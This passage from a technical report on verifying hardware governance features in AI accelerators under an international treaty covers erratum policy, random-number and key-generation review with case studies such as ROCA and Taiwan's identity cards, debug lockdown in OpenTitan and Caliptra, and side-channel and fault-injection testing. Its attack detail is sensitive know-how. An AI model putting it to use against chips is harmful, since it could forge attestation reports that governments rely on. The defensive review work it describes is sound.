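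The size of a change is a poor guide to how much earlier testing it invalidates. In Wang's example, a one-line edit to a control signal that feeds many parts of a chip may force the layout tools to move other circuits, which can change the timing far from the original fault. However, a large rewrite of an isolated block may leave its connections to the rest of the chip unchanged.

Changes to the root of trust are among the worst cases. If the maker corrects one instruction in the boot ROM, the measurements of the memory links probably still hold, provided nothing else in the layout has moved. But the team has to repeat its tests of interrupted updates, recovery, and whether the ROM rejects bad firmware, and the security reviewers have to recheck any conclusion that relied on the old code. The schedule needs to include time for this second review as well as for manufacturing.

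### Shipping with known faults

No maker corrects every fault. Before production, the team decides which of the remaining faults justify another respin. The rest go on a list of errata, which typically describes what triggers each fault, its effect and any workaround. The list may also indicate whether the maker plans to correct the fault in a later stepping. Leaving a fault in place is often sensible. If a fault occurs only under an unusual combination of settings that firmware can avoid, a five-month delay for a respin would harm customers more than the fault would.

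The survey's figures for FPGAs give some idea of how common such faults are. In 2020, 83% of FPGA projects had at least one serious bug that escaped into production, according to Foster's slides on that year's survey. Siemens puts the figure for 2026 at 98%. These figures may overstate the problem for fixed logic, because FPGA teams can reprogram their chips later and so have less reason to delay release. But a governance feature on an accelerator can't be reprogrammed that way.

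Two of the usual reasons for accepting an erratum, that the fault is rare and that a workaround exists, are not enough when the chip's owner may be the adversary. A fault that appears once in a hundred years of normal use hardly matters to a bank, but an owner who knows what conditions trigger it may be able to create them at will. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the owner can cause the fault and, if so, treat its probability as 1. A workaround, like any firmware update, counts only if the chip refuses to run the old version.

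How rarely a fault occurs still matters if the fault harms a compliant owner. If a fault makes the licence check fail wrongly once every ten years on each chip, a fleet of 100,000 chips will have about 27 such failures a day.

A commercial chip maker can keep the details of a dangerous fault private while it prepares a correction. Under a treaty, the maker has to assume that the state operating the chips knows every fault on the errata list. That state will want its experts to see the full list, because it has to know what the feature might do to its data centres, and it may also find faults by itself.

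This suggests that a verification block should ship with an erratum only if it meets two conditions. The maker must be able to fully describe the fault to the owner without making any report from the chip less believable, and the fault must not be able to stop a compliant chip more often than both governments have agreed to accept.

| Erratum | Ship? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chip sometimes answers a location check 2 milliseconds late | Yes, with a retry | It looks up to 300 km further away, never nearer |
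| A counter reads up to 0.1% too high | Yes, if both sides know | The owner loses a little of its allowance and can't hide any work |
| A counter misses operations when two units report together | Only if the error has a proven limit | The owner may be able to cause the condition, so inspectors must assume the largest possible error |
| The boot ROM accepts some firmware that the maker did not sign | No | Every later report could be false |
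| The random-number generator sometimes repeats its output | No, unless the chip always detects the fault and stops using the output | Keys made from repeated numbers may be guessable |

The counter that misses operations is the hardest case. If the engineers can prove that it never misses more than 1% of them, inspectors can lower the permitted total by 1% and the chip can ship. Tests that show no larger error don't prove this limit, because the owner may find a workload the engineers didn't try on which the counter misses more.

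The team whose launch depends on the answer should not apply the rule, because it could easily rewrite the specification so that the faulty behaviour counts as correct. Wang's framework blocks this by treating any change to the acceptance criteria as a new version that needs separate approval. For a chip under a treaty, both governments would have to approve the new version.

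## Testing random numbers and key generation

A chip's private key comes from its random-number generator. If the generator's output is predictable, an outsider can work out the key and impersonate the chip without stealing anything.

Functional tests do not reveal badly generated keys. Suppose a fault gave every chip the number 7 as its private key. Each chip's signatures would still verify against its public key. An engineer would notice the fault only by comparing several chips or by examining how they generate their keys.

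### From electrical noise to a device key

A digital circuit gives the same output whenever it starts from the same state with the same input, so a chip needs a physical source of noise to generate random numbers. Many chips use a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters whose signal keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Thermal noise makes each flip arrive slightly early or late. The chip reads this signal on a slower clock, and the timing errors that add up between readings make it hard to predict whether the next one will be 0 or 1.

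These raw bits are usually uneven, so the chip feeds many of them through a hash function that compresses them into a short seed, a step called conditioning. A deterministic generator, an ordinary algorithm, then expands the seed into as many random-looking bits as the chip needs. The key-generation code turns some of those bits into a private key. NIST, the US standards agency, has separate documents for these parts. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018), which engineers call SP 800-90B, covers the noise source and its tests.

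Later steps cannot make up for a bad noise source. If the raw bits behind a seed contain only 20 bits of real uncertainty, there are about a million possible seeds and so about a million possible keys. An attacker who knew the design could try them all. The output would still look random, because a good hash function produces random-looking output from any input.

The chip also needs random numbers for as long as it is in use. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, normally uses a new secret random number for every signature. If part of that number is predictable, someone who collects several signatures may be able to work out the private key, even if the chip leaks nothing physically while it uses the key. Some makers generate keys on factory equipment and load them into the chip, in which case the random number generator in that equipment needs the same review.

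### Min-entropy

Reviewers measure the quality of a noise source by its min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the likeliest value, p_max:

H = −log2(p_max)

A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a min-entropy of 1. A bit that is 1 about 71% of the time has a min-entropy of 0.5, so a chip would need at least 512 independent bits of this kind to collect 256 bits of min-entropy for a 256-bit seed.

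The more familiar Shannon entropy is an average, so it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a generator returns a perfectly random 128-bit number half the time and zero the other half. Its Shannon entropy is about 65 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who always guesses zero is right half the time.

### Reviewing the noise source

The review starts with a model of the noise source, because measurements alone can mislead. In slides on a draft of SP 800-90B, Kelsey, one of its co-authors, says the developer's documentation has to include a full description of the source, a justification for why it has entropy, an entropy estimate and an account of how the developer collected the data.

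Suppose a ring oscillator has a period of 1 nanosecond, and noise shifts each period by about 2 picoseconds. Random shifts partly cancel out, so after n periods the total shift is about 2 × √n picoseconds. If the chip reads the oscillator every microsecond, or 1,000 periods, the shift between readings is about 63 picoseconds, or 6% of a period. Someone who knew the oscillator's exact frequency and last position could predict most readings. The chip has to wait 62,500 periods between readings for the shift to reach half a period, which limits it to 16,000 readings a second.

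Designers can speed this up by combining the outputs of several oscillators. But the combined output looks irregular even without any noise, because oscillators with slightly different frequencies drift in and out of step. *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments* (Hill and Jackson, 2018) includes a graph of this problem. An engineer who looked only at the statistics could credit the source with far more entropy than it has.

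After the model, the engineers test raw samples, which they record before any conditioning. SP 800-90B calls for a million consecutive samples. Statistical estimators check these for bias and repeated patterns, and the engineers use the lowest entropy estimate. They then restart the source 1,000 times and record the first 1,000 samples after each restart. This reveals a source whose output varies within a run but starts nearly the same way each time. The source fails if the restart data give an entropy estimate less than half the original.

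Engineers also need to repeat the measurements at different temperatures and voltages, because both affect the noise and the speed of the oscillators. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013) warns that electrical coupling between neighbouring components can make free-running oscillators synchronise. The risk is probably higher next to an accelerator's busy arithmetic units, so the engineers should measure the source with the chip idle and at full load. They can use chips that have been through the 1,000-hour stress test to check the effect of ageing.

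The measurements are quick. If engineers test 20 chips at 15 combinations of temperature and voltage, and each restart takes two seconds, all the restarts take about a week on one test bench. Building the model and explaining unexpected results will probably take longer.

The review should end with the keys. The simplest test is to generate many of them and look for duplicates, but finding none proves little. If a generator can produce 2^n equally likely keys, the expected number of matching pairs among m keys is about m² / 2^(n+1). With one key from each of 100,000 chips and n = 30, that is about five pairs. With n = 40 it is about 0.005, so reviewers would almost certainly see no duplicates, even though an attacker could realistically try all 2^40 keys.

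### Health tests and false alarms

A noise source that passes review can still fail later, so the chip has to keep testing the raw bits while it runs. The repetition-count test in SP 800-90B raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row. After any given sample, the chance that a healthy source repeats it another C − 1 times is at most 2^(−H × (C − 1)). To keep this chance at or below a chosen limit α, the designer sets

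C = 1 + ceiling(−log2(α) / H)

where "ceiling" means rounding up. For α = 2^-20, or about one in a million, a source with H = 1 needs a cutoff of 1 + 20 = 21. A source with H = 0.5 needs 1 + 40 = 41, because long runs are more common in an uneven source.

One in a million sounds safe until the chip takes a million samples a second. At that rate, the highest possible frequency of false alarms is as follows:

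| α | Cutoff, H = 1 | Cutoff, H = 0.5 | One chip | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-20 | 21 | 41 | One a second | About 95,000 a second |
| 2^-40 | 41 | 81 | One every 13 days | About 7,900 a day |
| 2^-60 | 61 | 121 | One every 36,500 years | One every four months |

If the source gets completely stuck, a higher cutoff delays the alarm only slightly. With H = 1, raising the cutoff from 41 to 61 adds 20 microseconds. Even with a higher cutoff, a chip shouldn't shut down permanently after one alarm. It can discard the samples, test again and stop only if the fault persists.

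The repetition-count test misses any fault in which the value keeps changing. SP 800-90B adds a second test, which counts how often one value appears in a window of 1,024 bits. But a source that always alternates between 0 and 1 passes both tests, although every bit is predictable. Designers need extra tests for the patterns that their own circuit is likely to produce when it fails.

### Taiwan's identity cards

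Taiwanese citizens use government smart cards to file taxes and register cars online. Each card generates its own RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. If two cards generate the same prime, a quick calculation on their public keys reveals it.

In March 2012 Bernstein and colleagues downloaded about three million certificates from the public database. They found 103 keys with shared primes, using a calculation that took 45 minutes on four processor cores. One prime appeared in 46 keys. It was the first prime after 2^511 + 2^510, which a card would produce if its generator returned only zeros and its software then set the top two bits to 1. Other primes consisted mostly of a short repeated pattern such as 001. The researchers then looked for more primes with such patterns, which raised the number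 of broken keys to 184.

The Renesas chip was certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory checks a product against written security requirements. The laboratory was T-Systems, according to the researchers' companion website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*. The card and its operating system were also certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules.

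The chip had health tests that should have caught such extreme failures, but the Taiwanese authority estimated that about 10,000 cards went out with the tests switched off. The Common Criteria certificate left it to the card's software developer to process the random numbers. The FIPS certificate covered only a "FIPS mode" in which the health tests ran, and neither certificate prevented the card from having another mode.

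Taiwan had adopted these cards in 2006 or 2007, so the fault went unnoticed for about five years. At first the authority revoked only the certificates with shared primes, which left other weak keys in use. After the researchers sent a longer list in June 2013, it revoked those certificates too and began contacting 408 registration offices to trace and replace the remaining cards from the batch.

A laboratory that only sampled keys could easily have missed this fault. If all 184 weak keys came from the 10,000 cards and each card had two keys, fewer than 1% of the keys were visibly weak, and a laboratory that generated 50 keys would have had a 63% chance of seeing none of them. Checking that the health tests ran in every mode would have been faster and more reliable.

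### Infineon's ROCA flaw

The German chipmaker Infineon produced weak keys from a noise source that worked. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that its key-generation library built every RSA prime in the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the first few dozen primes or more, depending on the key length, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a vary from prime to prime. A number of this form has no small factors, so the chip wastes less time on candidates that turn out not to be prime. Nemec and colleagues think the library most likely used this form for speed.

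M is almost as long as the prime, which leaves little room for randomness. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits and M has 219. That leaves 37 bits for k, and a adds 62, so the prime contains only 99 bits of entropy. There are still too many possibilities to try, but mathematicians already knew how to recover a whole prime from about half of its bits, and the fixed structure revealed more than enough information to make this practical. At the computer rental prices of the time, breaking a 1,024-bit key would have cost at most $76, and a 2,048-bit key about $40,000, whereas nobody has a practical way to break a properly generated 2,048-bit key with today's computers.

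The library existed by 2012, and the researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, so the flaw had gone unnoticed for about five years. The library was in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria at EAL5+, which is higher than the Taiwanese chip's EAL4+. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. In Estonia, 55% of the keys they sampled from ordinary citizens' identity cards were vulnerable.

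The flaw also affected the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in 10 of the 41 laptops tested. A TPM is a security chip that can attest which software a computer has started. This is a close precedent for a governance feature, because an attacker who worked out a TPM's attestation key could forge its reports and hide modified software.

Microsoft, Google, HP and other vendors released software updates, according to *ROCA*, the CRoCS research group's page on the flaw. Many smart cards could not be updated because they held the library in read-only memory. Their users had to import keys generated elsewhere, choose a less affected key length or replace the card.

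A reviewer with the source code could have counted the possible primes on paper, but according to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification. They cite a similar published method that avoids the flaw by using a random value where Infineon's library used the constant 65537. A reviewer could easily miss that difference in compiled code.

A reviewer could have found the flaw from the keys alone. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, so any power of 65537 leaves either 1 or 10. Ordinary large primes leave all ten remainders from 1 to 10 about equally often. If a reviewer had divided 20 of Infineon's primes by 11, every remainder would have been 1 or 10, which has about a one in 95 trillion probability of happening by chance. Nemec and colleagues began their investigation after noticing unusual remainders of this kind in a large collection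 of keys.

### The YubiKey FIPS recall

A YubiKey is a small device that people plug into a computer to log in or sign documents. Its maker, Yubico, sold a FIPS version that ran extra self-tests at power-up. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019), these tests left up to 80 predictable bits in the random-number buffer, and the first operations after power-up used them. This did little harm to a 2,048-bit RSA key. But in an ECDSA signature, up to 80 of the 256 bits of the secret random number were the same each time, and an attacker with several such signatures could have reconstructed the private key. Yubico's other products did not have the fault.

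NIST first certified the device on 21 June 2018, after the laboratory UL tested it (NIST, *Certificate #3204*, 2018). Yubico itself found the fault about nine months later, in mid-March 2019, and had corrected devices available on 30 April. It offered to replace the affected ones, and by 13 June it estimated that most owners had a replacement or were getting one. NIST has revoked the certificate for the faulty versions. Yubico did not publish the number of devices, but *Yubico Security Keys with a Crypto Flaw* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a report that thousands of federal employees used them daily.

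The restart tests in SP 800-90B would probably not have caught this, because they examine the raw noise and the fault occurred later in the process. Reviewers should repeat them on the final output by restarting the device many times and looking for bits that never change. A fixed stretch of 80 bits would be obvious after a few restarts. The same test should cover waking from sleep, since Yubico advised customers to treat sleep and hibernation as restarts.

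### AMD's RDRAND and RDSEED faults

AMD's processors supply random numbers through two instructions. RDRAND returns the output of a deterministic generator, and RDSEED returns bits meant for seeding other generators. Each instruction sets a flag to show whether it succeeded, but both have returned bad numbers with the flag set to success.

In 2019, RDRAND on the new Ryzen 3000 processors returned all ones every time. Users noticed quickly because some versions of Linux would not start, as Launchpad's *AMD Ryzen 3000 series fails to boot* records. AMD corrected the fault in microcode, the replaceable code inside a processor, but users had to get the correction through their motherboard makers. That took about a month for prominent boards, according to Phoronix's *AMD Ryzen 3000 Series Playing Nicely With Latest Linux Distros*. Asus issued some later updates without the correction, according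 to Jerry's mailing-list post *0xFFFFFFFF is the loneliest number that you'll ever do*.

The RDSEED fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors was much harder to notice. The 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction returned zero too often, while the 64-bit form worked correctly. *PT-2025-44990* (Positive Technologies, 2025) reports that an engineer at Meta reliably triggered the fault by using memory heavily while software requested random numbers. Zen 5 processors had been on sale for more than a year when AMD published its security bulletin on 23 October 2025. AMD released microcode for its EPYC 9005 server processors five days later and scheduled updates for other products up to late December. In the meantime, it advised software developers to use the 64-bit form or treat a zero as a failure.

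AMD's bulletin covers processors for laptops, desktops and servers, but it doesn't give the number of chips or mention a certificate. Reading RDRAND ten times would have exposed the earlier fault. To find the RDSEED fault, engineers would have had to test each form of the instruction separately while the rest of the chip was busy. A microcode update can't repair a key that a chip has already generated from bad numbers, so the maker of a governed chip would also have to replace those keys.

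### Why certification missed the faults

Certification missed these faults partly because of its limited scope. The FIPS certificate for Taiwan's cards did not cover the mode in which the faulty cards ran. Yubico's certificate carried the caveat that the strength of its cryptographic keys depended on the available entropy, which the fault reduced. A government that relies on a certificate for a governance feature should check that the certificate covers every mode the chip can enter and the path from the noise source to the finished key.

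A laboratory also can't review what the maker withholds. Nemec and colleagues argue that certification rewards secrecy, because a product earns extra points if its implementation is hard for attackers to obtain. Secrecy may stop some attackers from finding a flaw, but in their view it also delays discovery, so more devices are in use when the flaw is found. This strengthens the case for showing the source code to both governments' experts when a chip operates under a treaty.

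Statistical tests on a random number generator's output can't prove that it is unpredictable, even with unlimited samples. Suppose a chip hashes its serial number with a counter. The results would pass any ordinary statistical test, yet anyone who knew the method and the serial number could reproduce them. A maker could do this deliberately with a secret number in place of the serial number, and the state operating the chips could not detect it from the output. The state's experts would need to see the raw noise and trace its path through the design.

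Nemec and colleagues suggest generating a key with two or more independent implementations, so that a single fault can't compromise it. They cite a proposal by Parsovs to split key generation between a card's manufacturer and its holder. In a governed chip, the manufacturer and the state operating the chip could each add a secret random number to the chip's own noise. If the noise source failed, neither could work out the key without the other's number.

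## Debug access and lockdown

A well-generated key gives no protection if the chip's owner can read it, and every new chip contains circuits for inspecting its internal state. According to Mishra and colleagues, over 20% of a chip's design area serves validation. Engineers depend on these circuits during bring-up and when customers return failed chips. But an owner who could use them might copy the attestation key, change the operation count or skip the licence check. The maker has to shut off this access before the chips ship, but would still like to be able to investigate later faults.

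### Ways into a chip

The main route for debug access is the test port, a few pins that usually follow a standard called JTAG. An engineer can use it to stop the processor, read its memory and run its code one instruction at a time.

Scan chains give even more access to a chip's internal state. A chip holds its working state in small storage cells, and test mode links these cells end to end so that a tester can shift in any pattern, run the chip for one clock cycle and shift out the result. Factories use this method to find defective transistors, but it works just as well for reading cells that hold a key. A chain of 10,000 cells clocked at 50 MHz can be read out in 0.2 milliseconds. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* points out that someone could also shift in values that put the chip into a different mode.

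Trace logic records selected signals while the chip runs, so it leaks any secret those signals carry. Many memories also have a back door that bypasses the normal protection, so that engineers can debug the memory controller.

Some test functions respond to registers that are not in the public manual. These can be the most dangerous, because software may be able to reach them without physical access to the chip. Leaving them out of the manual is poor protection against a state that can spend years searching for them. Finally, a chip may have manufacturing modes, in which a pin, fuse or firmware setting makes it skip checks that would slow down the factory. A reviewer should list the access paths from the RTL, since the manual may not be complete.

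### OpenTitan's life-cycle states

A chip closes these paths by moving through life-cycle states, which it records in fuses so that it can't return to an earlier state. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* documents one such scheme for an open-source root of trust. The table uses simplified names.

| State | What works | What a chip needs to enter it | What the maker writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nothing | Nothing: every chip starts here | Nothing |
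| Test, unlocked | Processor, debug, scan, memory back door | A token | Tokens for later moves |
| Test, locked | Nothing | No token | Nothing |
| Development | Processor and debug | Test-exit token | Root key and return token |
| Production | Processor only | Test-exit token | Root key and return token |
| Production end | Processor only | Test-exit token | As in production, but the chip can never enter the return state |
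| Return for analysis | Everything | The chip's own return token, unless it comes from the test state | Nothing it needs for service |
| Scrap | Only a readout of the state | No token | Nothing |

The company that makes the chip controls the tokens, which are secret 128-bit numbers. The first token takes a chip out of the raw state. It is the same for every chip, and the designers build a hash of it into the logic before tape-out. Leaking this token doesn't expose any keys, because a raw chip doesn't have any yet. But someone who had the token and stole a batch of raw accelerators might be able to run them without a working governance feature, so inspectors should count chips from the moment they leave the production line.

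In OpenTitan's unlocked test state, the manufacturer burns in the tokens for later state changes, and software can't read them afterwards. The hardware doesn't accept the root key in this state. A malicious tester could use a scan chain to get around OpenTitan's software protections.

Chips often travel from the factory to another company for packaging. For the journey, the maker can put them into the locked test state, which makes them as inert as raw chips. OpenTitan assumes that the factory and the packaging company do not collude to attack the chip's authentication. A treaty partner might not accept this assumption if both companies were in countries allied with the other side.

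The test-exit token then moves the chip into the development, production or production-end state. Development chips keep debug access for engineers writing software. In production, only the processor still works, and the maker can load the root key. Once the maker locks the fuses that hold the key, software can't read it.

If a production chip fails, the maker can reopen it with the chip's own return token. The hardware first erases the owner's data and code from flash memory and verifies the erasure. The only life-cycle state a reopened chip can move to is scrap. OpenTitan also derives the chip's keys partly from its life-cycle state, so a reopened chip can't reproduce the keys it had in production. This prevents the maker from reopening a customer's chip and impersonating the customer. It should also prevent a reopened chip from signing a convincing location report.

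A reopened accelerator may still be able to train AI models, so under a treaty the maker should scrap returned chips after analysing them, and both states should be able to check that it did.

Scrapping a chip requires neither a token nor the owner's consent. OpenTitan's controller accepts requests from software, so malicious firmware might be able to disable a chip permanently. A state with 100,000 foreign chips in its data centres would have good reason to object to this. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains the Caliptra root of trust, adapted OpenTitan's controller to discard any scrap or return request unless a particular pin on the chip is active. This helps only if remote software can't control the pin through the circuit board.

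OpenTitan limits each chip to 24 state transitions in its lifetime, including attempted ones. The chip counts an attempt before it checks the token, so interrupting the check doesn't give anyone a free guess. With 24 guesses, an attacker would have only a 1 in 179 million chance of guessing even a 32-bit token. But a chip that has used up its attempts stays in its current state permanently, so an owner could repeatedly enter wrong tokens to make it impossible to open. An inspector could still read the count and see that this had happened.

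### Permanent closure or a way back in

Permanently closing debug access is the safest choice against theft, because there is no unlock key to steal. But if 50 chips in a fleet of 100,000 stopped attesting after a year, the maker would have little chance of finding out why. A government should also check which functions a closed state disables. OpenTitan's production-end state permanently disables debugging. Caliptra's state of the same name prevents a chip from entering the return state, but the chip still accepts authorised debug requests.

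The second choice is an authenticated unlock, which Caliptra offers for chips in service. Someone sets a pin before the chip starts, and the chip sends out its identity and a fresh random number. The requester signs both with two private keys of different types, and the chip checks the matching public keys against a hash stored in its fuses. Because the signatures cover the chip's identity and the random number, they work only on that chip and only once. By default the chip holds eight hashes, and each can unlock a different level of access.

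OpenTitan's basic design has no temporary unlock in production. A safe unlock would have to expire after a set time and a set number of restarts, which requires extra storage and a protected timer. More importantly, an outsider could take over an unlocked chip without its processor detecting it, which the OpenTitan project considers too dangerous. An authenticated unlock also makes the signing key a target. *Debug Unlock*, documentation from the connected-device chipmaker Silicon Labs, warns customers that they may expose the key if they create unlock tokens without a hardware security module, a sealed device that keeps keys inside.

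Silicon Labs offers a debug unlock that preserves the contents of memory, and recommends it for failure analysis because the evidence survives, but a spy would also want those contents preserved. Caliptra clears the working copies of its secrets before it opens any debug access, and it can lock again only through a full restart. The main Caliptra specification, from CHIPS Alliance, classes every state with open debug access as insecure, however good the authorisation. Clearing the secrets also removes some evidence, so if a badly generated key was making a chip fail, engineers could no longer examine the key in use.

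For most work, engineers can use separate engineering samples, which are chips whose fuses are still blank. This gives them full access without putting any production secret at risk. However, the samples can't reproduce every fault in a customer's chip, and they are worth stealing because they are accelerators without governance settings.

For a governed chip, the best approach is probably to do most debugging on engineering samples and to debug returned chips with an unlock that destroys their secrets. The maker would be unable to investigate some rare faults in keys and stored data, but that seems less serious than keeping an unlock that could reveal the attestation key of any chip in the fleet.

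### Testing the chip again after lockdown

Engineers and security reviewers prefer to work on open chips because they can see inside them. But customers receive locked chips, which behave differently. In OpenTitan, locked and open chips derive different keys. An open chip also returns an error when software tries to access a forbidden register, while a locked chip doesn't. Firmware that waits for the error could work throughout the review and then hang on a production chip. OpenTitan also allows an external clock in test and return states, but not in production states.

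A pass on a chip that hasn't been locked down is provisional. After lockdown, the team has to repeat at least the tests of attestation, licence checks, firmware rejection and interrupted updates, using production settings and real certificates. It also has to try every debug path in every power state to confirm that the path is closed. With 12 paths and six power states, there are 72 combinations, and the team should try each one during start-up, in normal operation and after a failed unlock.

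Engineers can automate most of this, so the tests may take only days. Leaving them until last is risky because a hardware fault that makes a locked chip fail may need a respin, which takes about five months on the earlier assumptions. A team in a hurry should lock a few chips from the first silicon as soon as they can attest, even though it can't use them for ordinary debugging afterwards. If one of these chips fails, engineers have to reproduce the fault on an open chip, or reopen the locked one and accept that its keys will change.

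The move into production is easy to neglect because it comes last. An older OpenTitan manufacturing test plan gave detailed steps for locking and unlocking chips between factory stages, with a restart and a state check after each move. For the test-exit token, which takes a chip into production, the plan's entry was "No Tests Implemented". The project may well have added the test later, but a government should ask for its results before accepting any chip.

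### Intel's debug flaw

On 9 November 2021, Intel (2021) disclosed that someone with physical access to some of its processors could activate test or debug logic on a running chip without authenticating (CVE-2021-0146). A reviewer could have caught this design mistake by trying to switch on each test function of a locked production chip at every stage of operation, including after start-up.

Intel rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10. The usual scoring method gives a lower score to flaws that need physical access, which makes sense for a laptop that a thief would first have to steal. The owner of a governed chip has physical access from the first day, so a treaty body would have to rate such a flaw higher than its published score.

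Intel released firmware updates, but the fix was hard to distribute. According to Debian's *CVE-2021-0146*, an entry in the security tracker of a widely used version of Linux, the fix has to be in place before the processor has fully started. An operating system loads too late to supply it, so users depended on the makers of their circuit boards. The owner of a governed chip might refuse such a fix, so inspectors would need the chip to report whether the fix is installed. An owner with access to the debug logic might be able to fake that report.

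### Who should hold the unlock keys under a treaty

Suppose again that an American company makes the chips and China operates them. American inspectors might want to open a chip to confirm that its fuses and counters match its signed reports. Beijing would worry that the inspectors could copy an AI model from the chip's memory, or that the maker had kept a way in for American intelligence. Washington would worry that Chinese engineers with debug access could learn how to falsify the reports.

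Two Caliptra features would partly reassure Beijing. Nobody can open debug access through software alone, because the pin has to be active before the chip starts. The chip's attestation certificates also show whether debug access is open, so the owner can check its own machines. Both features depend on the root of trust working as documented.

Splitting control of the unlock can reduce the mutual suspicion. The closest documented precedent is OpenTitan's *SoC Debug Control (soc_dbg_ctrl)*, a design for larger chips that contain an OpenTitan root of trust. The maker authorises the deepest access, including scan, and the owner authorises ordinary hardware debugging. An owner can also require its own authorisation before the maker's will work. Each authorisation changes a different root key, so an opened chip can't pass as a closed one. OpenTitan designed this for a company and its customer,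 though, and rival states would need stronger guarantees.

For a treaty, the chip could require two signatures on the same random number, one from each state. This is simpler and safer than splitting one private key between them, because to sign, the states would have to join the halves on a computer that could keep a copy of the key. With more complicated schemes, the states can sign without joining the halves, but reviewers have more to check.

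Split control has several drawbacks:

- Either state can block an inspection by refusing to sign. The treaty can count a refusal as a violation, but the chip stays closed.
- The maker needs both governments' approval to investigate an ordinary fault, which could delay repairs by months. Giving the maker a separate unlock that first destroys all secrets would avoid this, but it would also give the maker a way in that Beijing doesn't control.
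- Both states have to be sure that the chip accepts no other key, so their experts have to review the boot ROM and the debug logic.
- The states have to choose their keys early. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the maker must burn in the fingerprints for production unlocks during manufacturing and then lock that part of the fuses. Governments that agree on split control after the chips have shipped can't add it to them.

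Limiting inspectors to an access level that shows the fuses and counters, but not the memory that holds AI models, might ease the fear of espionage. However, Caliptra lets each chip's designer decide what most of the levels open. So a treaty would have to list the exact functions available at the inspectors' level, and reviewers would have to test that it opened nothing else.

### Opening a sample of chips together

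The two states could instead leave working chips locked and jointly open a random sample. The owner would move its work to other machines and clear the selected chips' memory. Each chip would then produce a signed report while still locked, because opening it changes its keys and erases the owner's flash memory. With experts from both sides present, the inspectors would open each chip, compare what they found with its report, and scrap the chip.

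If the owner had altered 1% of its chips, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost about $9 million. That is affordable for a large fleet, but the states would have to agree on who would pay.

The main technical objection to joint opening is that a chip with altered circuits could produce false attestations and also return the values inspectors expect through its debug port. Joint opening is therefore better at detecting wrong settings and unlocked chips than at detecting altered hardware, which requires physically comparing the chip with the reviewed design.

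The chipmaker may object to giving inspectors scan access, since it can reveal valuable details of the design. Inspectors might also find a fault they could use against the chips still running. Holding the inspection in a shared laboratory, with equipment that never leaves, would reduce this risk, but the inspectors would still remember what they saw.

An owner with something to hide could scrap a selected chip or use up its unlock attempts before the inspection. The treaty should treat a chip that won't unlock as a failed inspection unless the owner can show an innocent cause. Some chips will fail by accident, so the states need to agree in advance how many unexplained failures they will tolerate. Sealing the machines as soon as the inspectors select them would give the owner less opportunity to interfere.

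## Security audit and laboratory attack tests

Locking a chip closes the attack routes its designers know about. A security review looks for the ones they missed, such as a boot ROM that accepts the wrong firmware under unusual conditions, or a signing circuit whose power use reveals its key. Reviewers both read code and attack real chips, and the code review can start long before first silicon.

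### Reading the design and testing the firmware

Reviewers begin with a threat model, which lists what the chip has to protect, who might attack it and what access they have. For a governance feature, the protected items would include the attestation key, the operation count, the licence record and the debug controls. The attacker would be the chip's owner, with a laboratory and years to use it. If the threat model leaves out an attacker, nobody will test for that attacker.

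The reviewers then read the RTL and the firmware. *A Survey on SoC Security Verification Methods at the Pre-silicon Stage* (Kibria, Farahmandi and Tehranipoor) describes how an experienced engineer selects the most exposed code, checks it line by line against a list of known weaknesses, and reports suspected faults with suggested repairs. The survey describes this process as slow and error-prone, and notes that the field has no standard measure of how secure a design is. A reviewer therefore has no obvious point at which to stop. The survey also cites a rule of thumb that a design change costs ten times as much at a later stage, which is a good reason to do most of the reading before tape-out.

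The next tests are fuzzing, in which a program sends the chip huge numbers of unexpected inputs, and negative tests, which check that the chip rejects what it should. Engineers can run much of this on firmware alone. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's review of the secure processor inside AMD's server chips. The reviewers built a fuzzer for the firmware's commands, and it found several simple faults they had already found by reading, plus one they had missed. They warn that fuzzing doesn't find cryptographic mistakes, which take expert reading and special test cases to find.

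Of the reviewers' methods, the most useful for checking a governance feature is probably to write down rules that must always hold and look for exceptions. One of their rules was that the firmware must never write a customer's data to memory unless that customer's encryption key is loaded, and they found a command that didn't check for the key. Reviewers of a compute meter could start from the rule that the count never goes down, and examine every command that can change it.

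### Attacking the chip

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it processes, so they can reveal a key even if the code is correct. To look for such a side channel, reviewers record the power use during many signatures. Each recording is called a trace. A common screening test compares n traces made with one fixed input and n traces made with random inputs. At each moment in the traces, the reviewers compute

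t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A / n + variance of B / n)

and treat a value beyond ±4.5 as a sign of a leak. Without a leak, this happens by accident about seven times in a million.

If the two means differ by 1% of the standard deviation of the noise, the reviewers need about 405,000 traces in each set to reach a t-statistic of 4.5. At 100 traces a second, collecting both sets takes just over two hours. A leak a tenth as large requires 100 times as many traces, which takes more than nine days. A report that a chip "passed" therefore means little without the number of traces. If the test finds a leak, the reviewers try to recover a key, because not every leak is usable.

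In fault injection, reviewers disturb the chip with a voltage dip, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser and see whether its checks still hold. They have to search for the right place, moment and strength. A block 2 mm square, scanned in steps of 20 micrometres, has 10,000 positions. Trying 500 moments and five strengths at each position takes 25 million attempts, or about two weeks at 20 a second. If the designers tell the reviewers which 5% of the block matters, the search takes about 17 hours.

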